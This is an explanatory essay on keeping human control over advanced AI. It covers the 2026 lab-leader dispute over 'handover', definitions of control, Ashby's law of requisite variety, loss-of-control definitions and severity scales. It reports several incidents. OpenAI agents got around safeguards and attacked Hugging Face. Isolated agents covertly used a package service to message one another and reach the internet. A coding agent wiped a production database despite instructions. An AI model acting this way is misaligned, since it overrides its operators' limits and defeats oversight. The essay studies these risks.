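# What keeping control over advanced AI, and over our future, could mean in practice

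## The demand that people stay in control of the future

Human control over artificial intelligence is people's ability to set attainable goals for AI systems and for the societies that depend on them, to change those goals, and to reach them reliably. Computer scientists have worried about losing this control since the 1950s. In the autumn of 2026, the worry led to a public dispute among the people who build the most capable systems. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic and the head of AI at Meta disagreed with one another, although all three said that people must stay in control of the future.

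A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT models. Developers train one by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well and performs useful tasks. Anyone with the files containing the weights and enough computers can run the model, which is why the theft or publication of weights matters so much for control. An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a long task instead of answering one question. Alignment is the work of making a model's goals agree with what people want. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. One possible route to it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with little human involvement.

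The demand is urgent because of what AI systems can already do in December 2026. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. In September, Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase, according to a company filing cited in The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. Frontier systems have also found critical security holes in the internet's core infrastructure. During a test in the summer, OpenAI's agents got around their safeguards and attacked outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI later called this a "warning shot", as The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* recounts.

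### Who said what

The argument began over how fast to develop AI. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay asking developers to slow down enough for safety work to catch up. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed. In a statement reported by The Free Press Journal, he warned that humanity could lose control of the future to AI, or that one person or company could use a very powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else. On 23 September both men took the same message to the United Nations Security Council. "We could lose control of the future to AI," Altman told it, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Up to this point, the two had no obvious disagreement.

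In early November, Altman wrote on X that people "should always be in control of the future" and should not cede it to superintelligence, and that this requirement "should ultimately constrain AI progress". The Tribune, which carried the post, also reported that Altman objected to a future in which humans perform whatever tasks AI systems consider worthy of reward. Altman named nobody but was probably criticizing Amodei, whose 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* had sketched, as one possibility, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think "makes sense to reward in humans". Later that month, Altman told the New York Times that control could pass to AI by accident or by design, and that handing it over would be a "terrible idea", according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

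Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, joined these calls on 22 November, two days after the Riemann proof. He argued that the proof shows models no longer lack intelligence, only know-how in particular fields, experiments and what he called "plumbing". Because AI research is much less demanding than the Riemann hypothesis, he reasoned, models will probably automate that too and begin to improve themselves. Progress in nearly every field could then become too fast for people to understand or monitor. Wang found it hard to imagine keeping control over self-improvement without constraints, or over a system "1000x smarter" than people. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he concluded in his post, which TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes at length. He wanted the whole industry to leave its "default path"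 but did not say whether Meta is on it, as The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* points out.

On 25 November, Mills (2026) wrote in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The case for this view is stronger than its critics admit. If an AI system can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, then refusing to let it decide leads to preventable deaths, and the refusal needs a justification. Proponents make a comparison with self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

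The claim that Anthropic's employees think this rests on unnamed sources. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) suspects that "top AI executives" in the article is largely code for a line that OpenAI likes to spread. Amodei's remarks are on the record, and Mills lists them. Amodei said that people will want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", that AI systems will lead research projects and give humans orders, and that fully autonomous weapons may one day be necessary to defend democracy. But he also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decide worse, and he doesn't propose in any of these remarks that AI should govern. He comes closest to that in the 2024 essay's sketch of an economy.

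There is better evidence for a related belief, that a handover is coming whether or not anyone wants it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this the industry's "silent consensus". In a Harvard lecture in October, Ball said that insiders share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with someone who builds AI at a large lab and expected a benevolent AI to rule over people permanently. He said this was not the outcome he preferred, but it was better than the one he feared most, that everyone might die. These are anecdotes, and Jan Leike, a prominent alignment researcher, has disavowed the consensus that Ball describes. Still, two observers with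 different loyalties encountered the same resignation, which calls for different counterarguments than enthusiasm would.

Amodei answered Axios on the day of the article, in a long post on X that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reprints. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Defenders of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it decides faster and better than democracy, he wrote, but even if they were right, people should not trade legitimacy and self-determination for efficiency. He said the same holds for rule by AI. His view on automating particular tasks was mixed. He also criticized some rival chief executives, who he wrote "repeat slogans like 'human control and agency'" without changing their products or facing the difficult questions behind the slogans.

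That charge is about half right. Meta had delayed its Muse model for months over safety, and OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost". These were real sacrifices, but they did not produce a product that leaves more decisions to its user than Claude does, and the leading companies, Anthropic included, kept releasing stronger models after their calls to slow down. OpenAI made a start on the difficult questions five days later with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They would rather never build it than surrender humanity's control by building it. Altman conceded that this was a "high-level idea" and that the details would matter a lot.

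The same complaint applies to Amodei. He wrote that people may want limits on recursive self-improvement but, as The Straits Times notes, did not say what those limits should be. Meanwhile, Anthropic told investors in the filing for its stock-market listing that each new Claude "directly accelerates development of the next".

### What the slogan leaves open

If some of the people building these systems regard rule by a kind AI as one of the better endings, then publicly demanding human control is a meaningful commitment, because it rules out a deliberate handover. It does much less to prevent the accidental handover that Altman also warned of, which could happen without anyone deciding on it. Guarding against that requires knowing who is supposed to be in control, of what, by what means, and how anyone would find out that they no longer were.

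The "people" who are supposed to stay in control could be almost anyone. On 24 September the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, told Donald Trump at the White House that both their countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Xi, Altman and Amodei could all agree with that statement, but they have different people in mind.

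AI companies currently make most of the important decisions about what to train, when to release it and to whom. Torres (2026) objects in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* that they do so without the public's consent. Altman partly agrees; he told the Security Council that the most important decisions could not be left to "labs in San Francisco alone". Governments disagree about who should make these decisions instead. Britain wants a single set of global standards, and France wants an international framework. The European Union has had a general AI law, the AI Act, since 2024. China's ambassador asked for stronger regulation but also for every country to be free to choose its technology. The United States opposes any global regulator, and Trump told the General Assembly that it "totally rejects" a "globalist scheme" to control AI (The Journal, *‘We will slow down as much as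 necessary’*). In the same week, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked for a multilateral framework with independent oversight.

Amodei answers that no single party should decide everything. Society will settle some questions, governments others, and companies and individual consumers the rest. This is a fair description of how free countries work, but it does not settle who prevails when a company and a government disagree about the same model. Both he and Altman say they fear power in too few hands, and whether that happens depends on how such disagreements are resolved.

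People who call for control over AI differ on what should be controlled. When Axios asked about ceding decisions to AI, part of Anthropic's reply was that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. That describes one system, but the question was about a society, which could lose control even if individual systems are trained this way. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that one reason OpenAI's essay gives for its proposed limits is that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. Every model could also obey its operator while the operators, trying to keep up with competitors, hand AI one decision after another until the public has little left to decide. Many speakers at the United Nations meant something narrower than control of a whole system or society. For President Volodymyr Zelenskyy of Ukraine, control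 meant that people, not AI, should decide what happens on the battlefield.

**By what means.** Most proposals belong to one of four families:

- Industry standards are written rules of good practice that companies adopt by choice, or because a law or contract refers to them.
- Law imposes duties on developers, from disclosing their safety tests up to obeying a government that blocks a release.
- Security restrictions limit who may obtain AI chips, model weights, access to models or dangerous findings.
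- Limits on development slow the building of more capable systems, cap it or stop it.

Their supporters disagree about the basic direction. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes companies lobbying Washington with rival plans, some for making AI safe by spreading powerful systems widely and others for containing them. Security restrictions make sense if the aim is containment, but they do harm if safety depends on wide access. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, opposes an industry-wide slowdown, arguing that companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor in Montreal, thinks regulation is not enough and wants an immediate and indefinite international moratorium on frontier development.

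The labs say they cannot stop alone because a company that slows down falls behind, so someone outside must slow them all. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs a UN panel on AI, disagrees, arguing that the companies chose to race. "The race is not a law of nature," he told the Security Council, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. Companies that chose to start the race may still be unable to end it alone, and Bengio too asks governments for binding international rules.

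Mowshowitz is more pessimistic than any of them. He writes that most company leaders know a handover is unwanted but have no better plan. The only alternative he does not consider worse is not building superintelligence at all. The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes using trusted AI systems to monitor the others and keep them below the level at which they endanger the world. Mowshowitz notes that even this needs a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set one.

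**Measuring control.** Wang's "1000x smarter" has no unit. OpenAI has proposed one, and wants to set thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text (lower is better). The company calls this its closest approximation to a model's IQ and has decided to publish its own progress on it. Perplexity may well track capability, but it doesn't measure whether people can stop or correct a model. OpenAI would therefore add other evaluations, and would let developers past the first threshold only if they can still monitor what their models do. In the same essay, OpenAI acknowledges that monitoring has become harder as models have improved, and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Amodei asked the Security Council for common tests for loss of control and for ways to verify what models can do. Those tests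 would examine individual models, and nobody in the dispute proposed a way to test whether a society is still in control of its future.

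## What it is to be in control

To test whether a society still controls its future, we first need to define control. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that much of the writing on losing control to AI never does this. They define a person or group as being in control if it can set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and can reliably achieve them. A goal is a state of the world that someone wants, or a range of acceptable states.

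Each part of the definition rules something out. Nobody can travel faster than light, so that is not an attainable goal. Winning the lottery is possible, but nobody can do it reliably without cheating. The sun will rise whatever people do, so nobody controls the sunrise. What counts as attainable also changes over time. A moon landing was out of reach for most of history but had become a realistic goal by the mid-twentieth century. The definition sets no numerical threshold for "plausibly" or "reliably". Both depend on the people who set the goal and on their circumstances, which causes some trouble later.

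The definition doesn't involve control *over* anything. A school teacher can be in control of a lesson, and a party in control of a country, without operating it like a machine. Engineers usually think of control as making a machine behave as they want, which suits a power station but not these cases. Power over things is also not enough to be in control, since a farmer with a splendid harvest who cannot cook will still go hungry.

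Chin and colleagues distinguish an entity, which sets a goal, from the system it uses to reach that goal. If a manager wants an office at 20°C, the manager is the entity, and the thermostat and heating are the system. A system can include ministries, laws and habits as well as machines, and it can overlap with the entity. For example, the United States set itself the goal of putting a man on the moon and pursued it with up to 400,000 of its own workers. A system can also contain other entities. A delivery company works through drivers who have their own goals, and it may soon work through AI agents. Chin and colleagues count AI agents as entities if they behave as though they pursue goals, whether or not they are conscious.

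### A government facing frontier AI

On one account, an entity needs four things to be in control: the ability to set and reset goals, a working control loop, requisite variety, and subordinates whose goals agree well enough with its own. The entity could be, for example, a national government that wants its people to benefit from frontier models without a catastrophe.

Governments drop some goals, fail at others and have to choose again. Chin and colleagues arrange goals in a hierarchy, with ideals such as a free society at the top and strategic, tactical and operational goals below, and they argue that flexibility about the lower goals protects the higher ones. A tourist stuck in traffic on the way to the airport can still have the holiday by changing route or booking a later flight, but loses it by refusing to leave the planned route. A legislature that deadlocks over one AI bill has lost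 the ability to set goals in that area, though it may work well in others.

AI can also take this ability away quietly. A government might buy an expensive AI system to run its benefits office, later want the office to do something different, and find that replacing the system costs too much or that nobody can switch it off. Chin and colleagues therefore advise organisations to let AI set only low-level goals, which people can check before or soon after acting on them. They say AI should only advise on strategy, where a mistake may not show for years. This advice is sensible but weaker than it looks because, as they acknowledge, people who use such tools for long enough come to defer to them.

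The government also needs a control loop, the repeated cycle of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do, and acting. One broken step can be enough to lose control. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, and the crew lost control of the aircraft. In 1986, engineers correctly identified the danger that cold posed to the space shuttle Challenger's rubber seals, but NASA's managers decided to launch anyway. In the racing driver Ayrton Senna's fatal crash in 1994, the steering column broke, so he could no longer steer.

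For a government, sensing means finding out what models can do, who uses them and what has gone wrong, and the companies hold much of that knowledge. Deciding requires a reasonably accurate idea of how developers and users will react to a rule, and acting requires some power over them. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), a paper on overseeing AI agents, sets out what a law needs for this to work. Someone must be able to measure the condition the law sets and have a channel for observing it, and there must be a rule for deciding what to do with the result and a way to intervene. A statute that forbids "dangerous" models without providing a way to measure danger fails at sensing, however severe its penalties.

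### Ashby's law of requisite variety

A government with clear goals and a sound feedback loop can still fail because it has too few possible responses. It needs requisite variety, which means having enough different responses to deal with the disturbances that can occur. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby turned this idea into a theorem that can be proved by counting alone.

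Ashby imagines a game played on a table of outcomes. One player, the disturbance, picks a row. The other, the regulator, sees that choice and picks a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. Suppose there are 12 rows, for 12 kinds of disturbance, and 3 columns, for 3 responses, and that no outcome appears twice in the same column. Any particular outcome then appears at most three times in the table, so the regulator can produce it against at most 3 of the 12 disturbances. To cover all 12, the regulator has to accept at least 12/3 = 4 different outcomes however well it plays, and some tables force it to accept more.

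In general, *r* kinds of disturbance and *c* responses leave at least *r/c* kinds of outcome. Ashby prefers to measure variety in logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction, so the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety of responses. In the example, the minimum is log₂ 12 − log₂ 3 = log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

The bound rests on the assumption that no column repeats an outcome. In other words, if the regulator always gives the same response, every difference between disturbances shows up as a difference in outcomes. The world is often kinder than that. If one response can produce the same outcome against *k* different disturbances, the minimum falls to *r/(ck)*, rounded up to a whole number. With 12 kinds of disturbance:

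| Responses available | Fewest kinds of outcome if no response repeats an outcome | Fewest if a response can give the same outcome against two disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 |

A controller doesn't always need at least as many responses as there are disturbances, though people often quote the law without this assumption, as if it did. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium looking for food and avoiding poison, which copes with a complicated environment using only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movements.

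Suppose an AI regulator can warn a developer, fine it or suspend its model. Suspension ends many kinds of trouble in the same way, so its column repeats the same outcome, and a government that can suspend models can manage with a short list of other powers. But suspension does nothing about trouble that continues after the model stops, such as a copy of the weights on someone else's computers, so the government needs other responses for that. Ashby requires only that outcomes stay within an acceptable set, so a regulator that allows four kinds of outcome hasn't failed if people can tolerate all four.

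The game gives the regulator the advantage of moving second, when it knows what it faces. Ashby warns that this kind of regulation becomes impossible if the outcome begins to take shape before the regulator responds. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* points out a similar weakness in audits on a fixed date, which act once against agents that keep producing new behaviour. Chin and colleagues give the example of the Swiss air force, which in 2014 operated only in office hours. When an incident occurred outside those hours, Switzerland had to call on the French and the Italians. In their terms, it had the intrinsic variety (the aircraft) but not the effective variety (the responses it would actually make). A government that has strong legal powers but never dares to use them also lacks effective variety.

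The theorem is certain because it concerns possible arrangements in a table and, as Ashby puts it, "owes nothing to experiment". For the same reason, a government cannot use it to work out how many kinds of disturbance frontier AI will cause, and a credible count would be very hard to make. The theorem is more useful as a reminder to watch both the disturbances and the responses available to institutions. AI gives institutions new responses, but they can also lose old ones by adopting it. Klarna, a fintech company, had AI assistants handle two-thirds of its customer-service chats and shrank its staff, then admitted that it had gone too far and started hiring again. AI also adds disturbances, such as the fake evidence that courts now have to deal with, which costs much more to check than to make.

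Ashby also hints at how people could tell whether they are in control. If an air conditioner is really good, a person inside with the blinds drawn cannot tell what the weather is like. But a steady indoor temperature is weak evidence of control, because mild weather can produce it too. To choose between two temperature-controlled water baths, Ashby would expose both to similar disturbances for a day and compare the temperature records. A government could run similar drills, for instance by cutting its own offices off from an AI model they rely on and seeing what still works.

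### Subordinates with goals of their own

Ashby's law of requisite variety implies that a single ruler is a very poor regulator. According to Ashby, Hitler's control over Germany, commonly described as total, was by this law "just 1 man-power". Rulers get past this limit by working through other people, but those people's responses add to the ruler's own only as long as they pursue compatible goals.

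Subordinates' goals can differ from those of whoever is in charge, as long as they are compatible. A delivery company has no reason to care whether its driver wants to learn the guitar, as long as the parcels arrive. But if the driver steals the load, he is in control instead of the company. Subordinates can also get in each other's way without being disloyal, as when one manager keeps dismissing staff to cut costs while another keeps hiring to raise output. A government could easily end up like this, with one ministry courting AI companies while another tries to restrain them.

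Incentives help, but they often reward a stand-in for the goal. The bank Wells Fargo rewarded its staff for opening new accounts, and staff opened fake ones. Similarly, a government that rewards developers for passing a safety test should expect models that pass the test but may not be safe.

Tighter rules can improve alignment, but they reduce variety, because a subordinate who may only follow instructions can no longer improvise. A safety agency that needs a minister's signature for every step will do what the minister wants, but it will be little use when a model does something nobody expected. Chin and colleagues connect this with the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's "control paradox", the idea that keeping control of the larger goal often requires giving up some control over the details.

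### Levels of control, and who holds it

Absolute control doesn't exist, and nobody needs it. A shepherd with a dog controls the flock without commanding each sheep. It matters more whether a failure at one level spreads to the next, and Chin and colleagues use the Titanic to show how it can. With only four flooded compartments, the ship could have stayed afloat and would probably have reached New York. The collision flooded five, so the crew lost the ship. The passengers would probably still have reached New York if there had been enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, but well over half of them died.

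The captain lost both his ship and his life. Some survivors lost their belongings and arrived late but still achieved their most important goals, staying alive and getting to America. So whether control was lost depends on the person and the goal. Chin and colleagues represent the role of the goal with a function, *f(g, s)*, which is "yes" if *g* is a plausible goal and *s* is a system with a high chance of reaching it. Because the chance only has to be high, a single failure doesn't prove that the answer was "no". An entity controls a particular goal *g* if it has a system *s* for which the answer is "yes". To be in control without qualification, it must also be free to set other goals.

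The same applies to "the people" who are supposed to stay in control of AI. In a democracy, voters keep the government's goals close to their own by threatening to vote it out. A government can reverse this by restricting what its citizens may say, and AI could make that much easier. Humans would then still be in control, but only those in government. Control can also be lost without anyone else gaining it. If ministries, banks and newspapers all depend on a model that stops working, they all lose control at once.

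Most definitions of control in the AI literature, including official ones, concern control of a system, meaning the ability to direct, correct or stop a particular AI system. Chin and colleagues care more about control of outcomes, meaning a group's ability to decide what happens to it and to bring that about, whether or not it directly commands every AI system. They argue that enough disruption will make people lose control of outcomes even if no AI system gains it. This usefully corrects stories in which people lose nothing until a machine seizes power. But they acknowledge that a sufficiently capable system could create more disturbances than any human institution can handle, and that a society that has lost control of such a system will then soon lose control of outcomes too.

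### Humanity as a whole

Altman's warning that "we" could lose control of the future seems to refer to the whole species, but it is odd to describe humanity as being in control. It has no central authority, no explicit objectives and no control loop that anyone designed. Its goals emerge from billions of people arguing, trading and imitating one another. Even so, it has sometimes acted like a single entity with a complete control loop. For example, scientists noticed that CFCs, a group of industrial chemicals, were thinning the ozone layer, governments agreed to ban them, and the bans worked well enough for the layer to begin recovering.

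Of the four conditions, goal-setting is the hardest to find at this scale. Chin and colleagues point to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals and to climate treaties, and suggest that it may help that such processes are slow, because this leaves time to check whether a new goal is good for people. That is plausible for ideals, but much less so for the practical rules beneath them, which have to keep up with AI models. Chin and colleagues also worry about an ideology that would have humanity let AI set its goals, and mention "successionists" who are open to digital species replacing people. The lab employee who expected a benevolent AI to rule permanently held a milder and more reluctant version of this view.

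Humanity gets its requisite variety from its many peoples and institutions, which do things differently and so tend to fail for unrelated reasons and at different times. By late 2025 three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supplied an estimated 88% of the language models that businesses reach through programming interfaces. The figure covers only one market, but it shows how quickly the mistakes of many separate decision-makers could become the shared mistakes of a few similar models. Chin and colleagues compare this to a country that lives on a single crop. They propose obligations that grow with a company's importance to society, like those bank regulators already impose on the largest banks.

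The goals themselves can also drift. In a 2023 experiment with roughly 5,000 users of X, which Chin and colleagues cite, switching on the algorithmic feed made people's political attitudes more conservative, and the shift persisted after they went back to a chronological feed. This shows that software can influence what people want without anyone having decided on the direction, but one experiment on one platform can't show that humanity's goals have moved, let alone for the worse.

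The control loop could pass to AI in a similar way. Each country's armed forces may be acting sensibly if they hand decisions to AI because they expect their rivals to do so, but humanity as a whole could lose a say in its wars. Many small losses of this kind could add up to gradual disempowerment.

### Three test cases

Suppose first that a society's AI reliably gives people what they asked for twenty years ago, and that they can no longer change the request. Ashby distinguishes a controller, which chooses the target, from a regulator, which hits it, and shows that a perfect regulator gives the controller complete control over the outcome. Here the regulator still works, but the controller can no longer give it a new target. Ashby's law would not reveal this problem, because his book assumes throughout that outside considerations have already fixed the goal. Under Chin and colleagues' definition,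 the society is in control of one goal but has lost control in general. It may not notice for years if people go on wanting the same things, but the loss will matter as soon as circumstances change or a new generation disagrees with the old one.

A government that can stop any AI model but cannot feed its people has complete control of AI systems, but has lost control of an outcome its people care about much more. If the food supply comes to depend on the models, stopping them would cause a famine, so the government will hardly ever dare to use its off switch. Its legal powers haven't changed, but its effective variety, the range of actions it can realistically take, has shrunk in a way that counting off switches would not reveal.

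A people may debate, vote and set its goals freely, yet always fail to reach them. It has a kind of self-determination but not control, because the definition also requires reaching the goals. If the goals were never attainable, the fault lies in the goal-setting. Chin and colleagues compare this to an unemployed person who applies only for jobs far beyond their qualifications, which reduces their chances of getting any job. If the goals were attainable, the fault lies in the loop, the variety or the subordinates.

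This last case also exposes a weakness in the definition, because a people that always fails could regain control by wanting less. If it set only goals that its rulers or its machines were going to allow anyway, it would achieve them reliably. Chin and colleagues could answer that such modest goals are misaligned because they no longer serve the people's higher goals. That answer works only while the people still hold those higher goals, and resignation may wear those down too.

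Mathematical measures of human power account for resignation better. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) bases its measure on a person's ability to attain a wide range of possible goals, whatever the person wants. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) describes its measures as basically functions of the effective number of goals that people can attain. By either standard, people who have learned to want little still have little power if they could attain little else. But these measures have a gap. If the AI would obey a new request but people have lost the capacity to form one, the count of attainable goals stays high despite the loss. Chin and colleagues' condition that an entity must be able to reset its goals covers this case. A serious test of a society's control would therefore need to assess both how many futures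 are open to the society and whether it can still change its goals.

### Two objections to the definition

If control means reliably getting what one aims for, then any failed policy seems to count as a loss of control, and the term becomes too broad to identify problems that merit a United Nations summit. Chin and colleagues' own examples invite this objection, since they include missed trains, lost elections, and a marketing slogan that led to the head of Starbucks Korea losing his job. They accept that people lose control of things all the time, and reply that the aim should be to make the losses recoverable. A driver whose truck skids on a wet road and straightens out has lost control briefly, but the loss is permanent if the truck hits a pedestrian.

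The reply is mostly convincing. Because the definition requires reliability and not perfection, one failed policy is weak evidence that a government lacks control, and a government that notices the failure and tries something else is showing control. But the reply makes control depend mostly on the ability to recover from failure. The claim that "we are losing control" means little unless the speaker specifies who is losing it, over which goal, and whether they could get it back. The definition also sets no threshold for reliability. If those who set a goal also decide what counts as reliable, a government can judge itself by a standard it chose. The people who live with the results should have a say in that standard.

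The other objection is that humanity never had control to lose. In *Are We Losing Control?* (2021), the computer scientist Edward A. Lee argues that technology evolves in a Darwinian way, with humans supplying the mutations, rather than being designed from the top down as people like to think. The technologies that spread best survive, and they shape the people who make the next ones. In *Are We In Control?* (2024), Lee adds that making every deliberate design decision ethically would give little assurance about the results. On the website Rorotoko, he writes that people who fear losing control of AI "will not be reassured" by his argument.

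Lee is probably right that nobody planned the course of technology. That would mean people lacked control over it if control required top-down design, but people can set and reach goals without such a design. They could notice the damage from CFCs and stop it without anyone having planned the spread of CFCs. If good intentions at the design stage guarantee so little, it matters more that people can see what a technology is doing and correct it afterwards.

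The theorists Watson and Brezovec call control a collapsing fantasy. They think nobody can command a society from outside, only disturb it and become attuned to how it works. Chin and colleagues give them a similar answer, that someone who understands how a society works and can reliably nudge it towards a goal already has control under the definition.

Protecting the ozone layer is still only one success, and it was probably easier than controlling AI will be. CFCs could not adapt to the ban, whereas AI systems, and the companies that profit from them, can change their behaviour in response to a rule. The example refutes the claim that humanity has never controlled anything, but it gives little reason to expect the same success with AI.

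## When an AI system is out of control

Official definitions of loss of control mostly concern control of a system, but they disagree about how severe and how lasting the failure must be. This disagreement began to matter in practice in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. California's emergency office concluded that the state's AI law did not require OpenAI to report the attack.

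### Six definitions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio and a large group of experts, applies the term "loss of control" only when AI systems are operating outside anyone's control and regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition referred to "no clear path to regaining control", which left it unclear whether cases where recovery was possible but extremely costly counted. The new wording includes them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts it because that wording limits emergency planning to catastrophes, which need a different kind of response from lesser failures.

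*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international research agenda, keeps the phrase about having no clear path. The previous edition gave artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, as an example of the systems it covered. The new one refers only to "advanced AI systems". It also allows for many causes, from accidents to people deliberately releasing highly autonomous agents.

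RAND, an American research organisation, defines loss of control as human oversight failing to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, defines it as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Neither definition depends on whether people can regain control.

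The widest of the six comes from a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025. It covers any AI system, however weak, and lists seven kinds of behaviour, including acting against instructions, breaking an operator's rules, working outside the intended scope and subverting a shutdown mechanism. California's SB 53, by contrast, makes loss of control of a frontier model a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury. Legislators had narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

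Some of these definitions concern oversight and others control, and a developer can lose one without the other. It loses oversight when it no longer knows what its system is doing, and control when it can no longer change what the system does. For example, a company may be able to shut its system down but never learn that it should. RAND's definition covers that case, but the Safety Report's probably doesn't, because it is hard to call a system "outside of anyone's control" if its developer could stop it at any moment.

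Writers also disagree about how capable the system must be. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, found that some authors reserve the term for superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Under the wider definitions, products already on sale qualify. Stix and colleagues mention a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told not to change anything. This case fits the EU's wording, because nobody was reliably directing the agent, but not the Safety Report's, because regaining control was simple. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) complained that the term covers a "very wide spectrum", which technically includes even a chatbot that gets around one of its guardrails.

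### Putting loss of control on a scale

If the term covers everything from a rude chatbot to human extinction, it makes sense to grade cases by severity. The Institute for Security and Technology uses warning levels from 0 to 5. Stix and colleagues based their scale on the scenarios researchers have in mind when they warn about loss of control.

The researchers searched 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies for detailed explanations of how an AI system could bring about some outcome. They kept scenarios that met at least one of the four definitions in the EU Code, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, and the 2025 editions of the Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus. This left 40 scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. Four of the 12 end in human extinction. The others include engineered pandemics, a large war and failures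 of critical infrastructure.

Stix and colleagues placed the 12 on a graph with two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how difficult it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. They used economic damage as a stand-in for both and converted it to a logarithmic score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

Damage of $1 scores 0 and damage of $550 trillion scores 100. They then divided the graph into three degrees:

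- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. The damage stays below $1.4 billion, a score of 62.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but still possible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as an event can be, such as human extinction.

The $1.4 billion comes from a 2011 risk assessment in which the US Department of Homeland Security treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted the $1 billion for inflation.

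The three degrees are useful vocabulary, but the graph adds less than it seems to. Each scenario gets the same dollar figure on both axes, so the graph cannot show an event that is severe but brief, or mild but very hard to stop. Stix and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the two values are roughly equivalent for their scenarios. The least costly of the 12 would cost $30 billion, over twenty times the threshold, so none is a deviation, and the scenarios cannot help determine where the lower boundary should be. Extinction may be overrepresented because its cost is unusually easy to calculate, while gradual disempowerment is missing because its outcome is too uncertain to put a dollar figure on.

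Researchers don't yet understand well which capabilities and tendencies lead an AI system out of control, so Stix and colleagues recommend managing the system's deployment context, affordances and permissions. The deployment context is what the system is for and where it runs. An operator should decide whether the setting is high-stakes, as in a power grid or in AI research itself, and whether a failure could spread to connected systems. Affordances are the resources and opportunities the system has for affecting the world, such as an internet connection. The operator should ask whether the task requires each one, and think through every action it makes possible, including those nobody intends. Permissions are what the system is authorised to do with its affordances, and should be the minimum the task requires.

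Stix and colleagues expect commercial and strategic pressure to lead to capable systems getting more access in more important places. They argue that society will eventually reach a "state of vulnerability" in which a single malfunction could cause a loss of control. Solving alignment would not remove this danger, because a well-aligned system can still malfunction.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

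Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The attack on it grew out of events at OpenAI two months earlier, which OpenAI described in a technical report on 26 August. In May, OpenAI was training a research model that it did not plan to release. It gave many of the agents running on this model no internet access and no way to contact one another. But they could use an internal service that supplied software packages, and on 12 May one agent used it to leave a note asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and began writing their own, turning the service into a message board. By 26 May, agents had also used the service to reach the internet.

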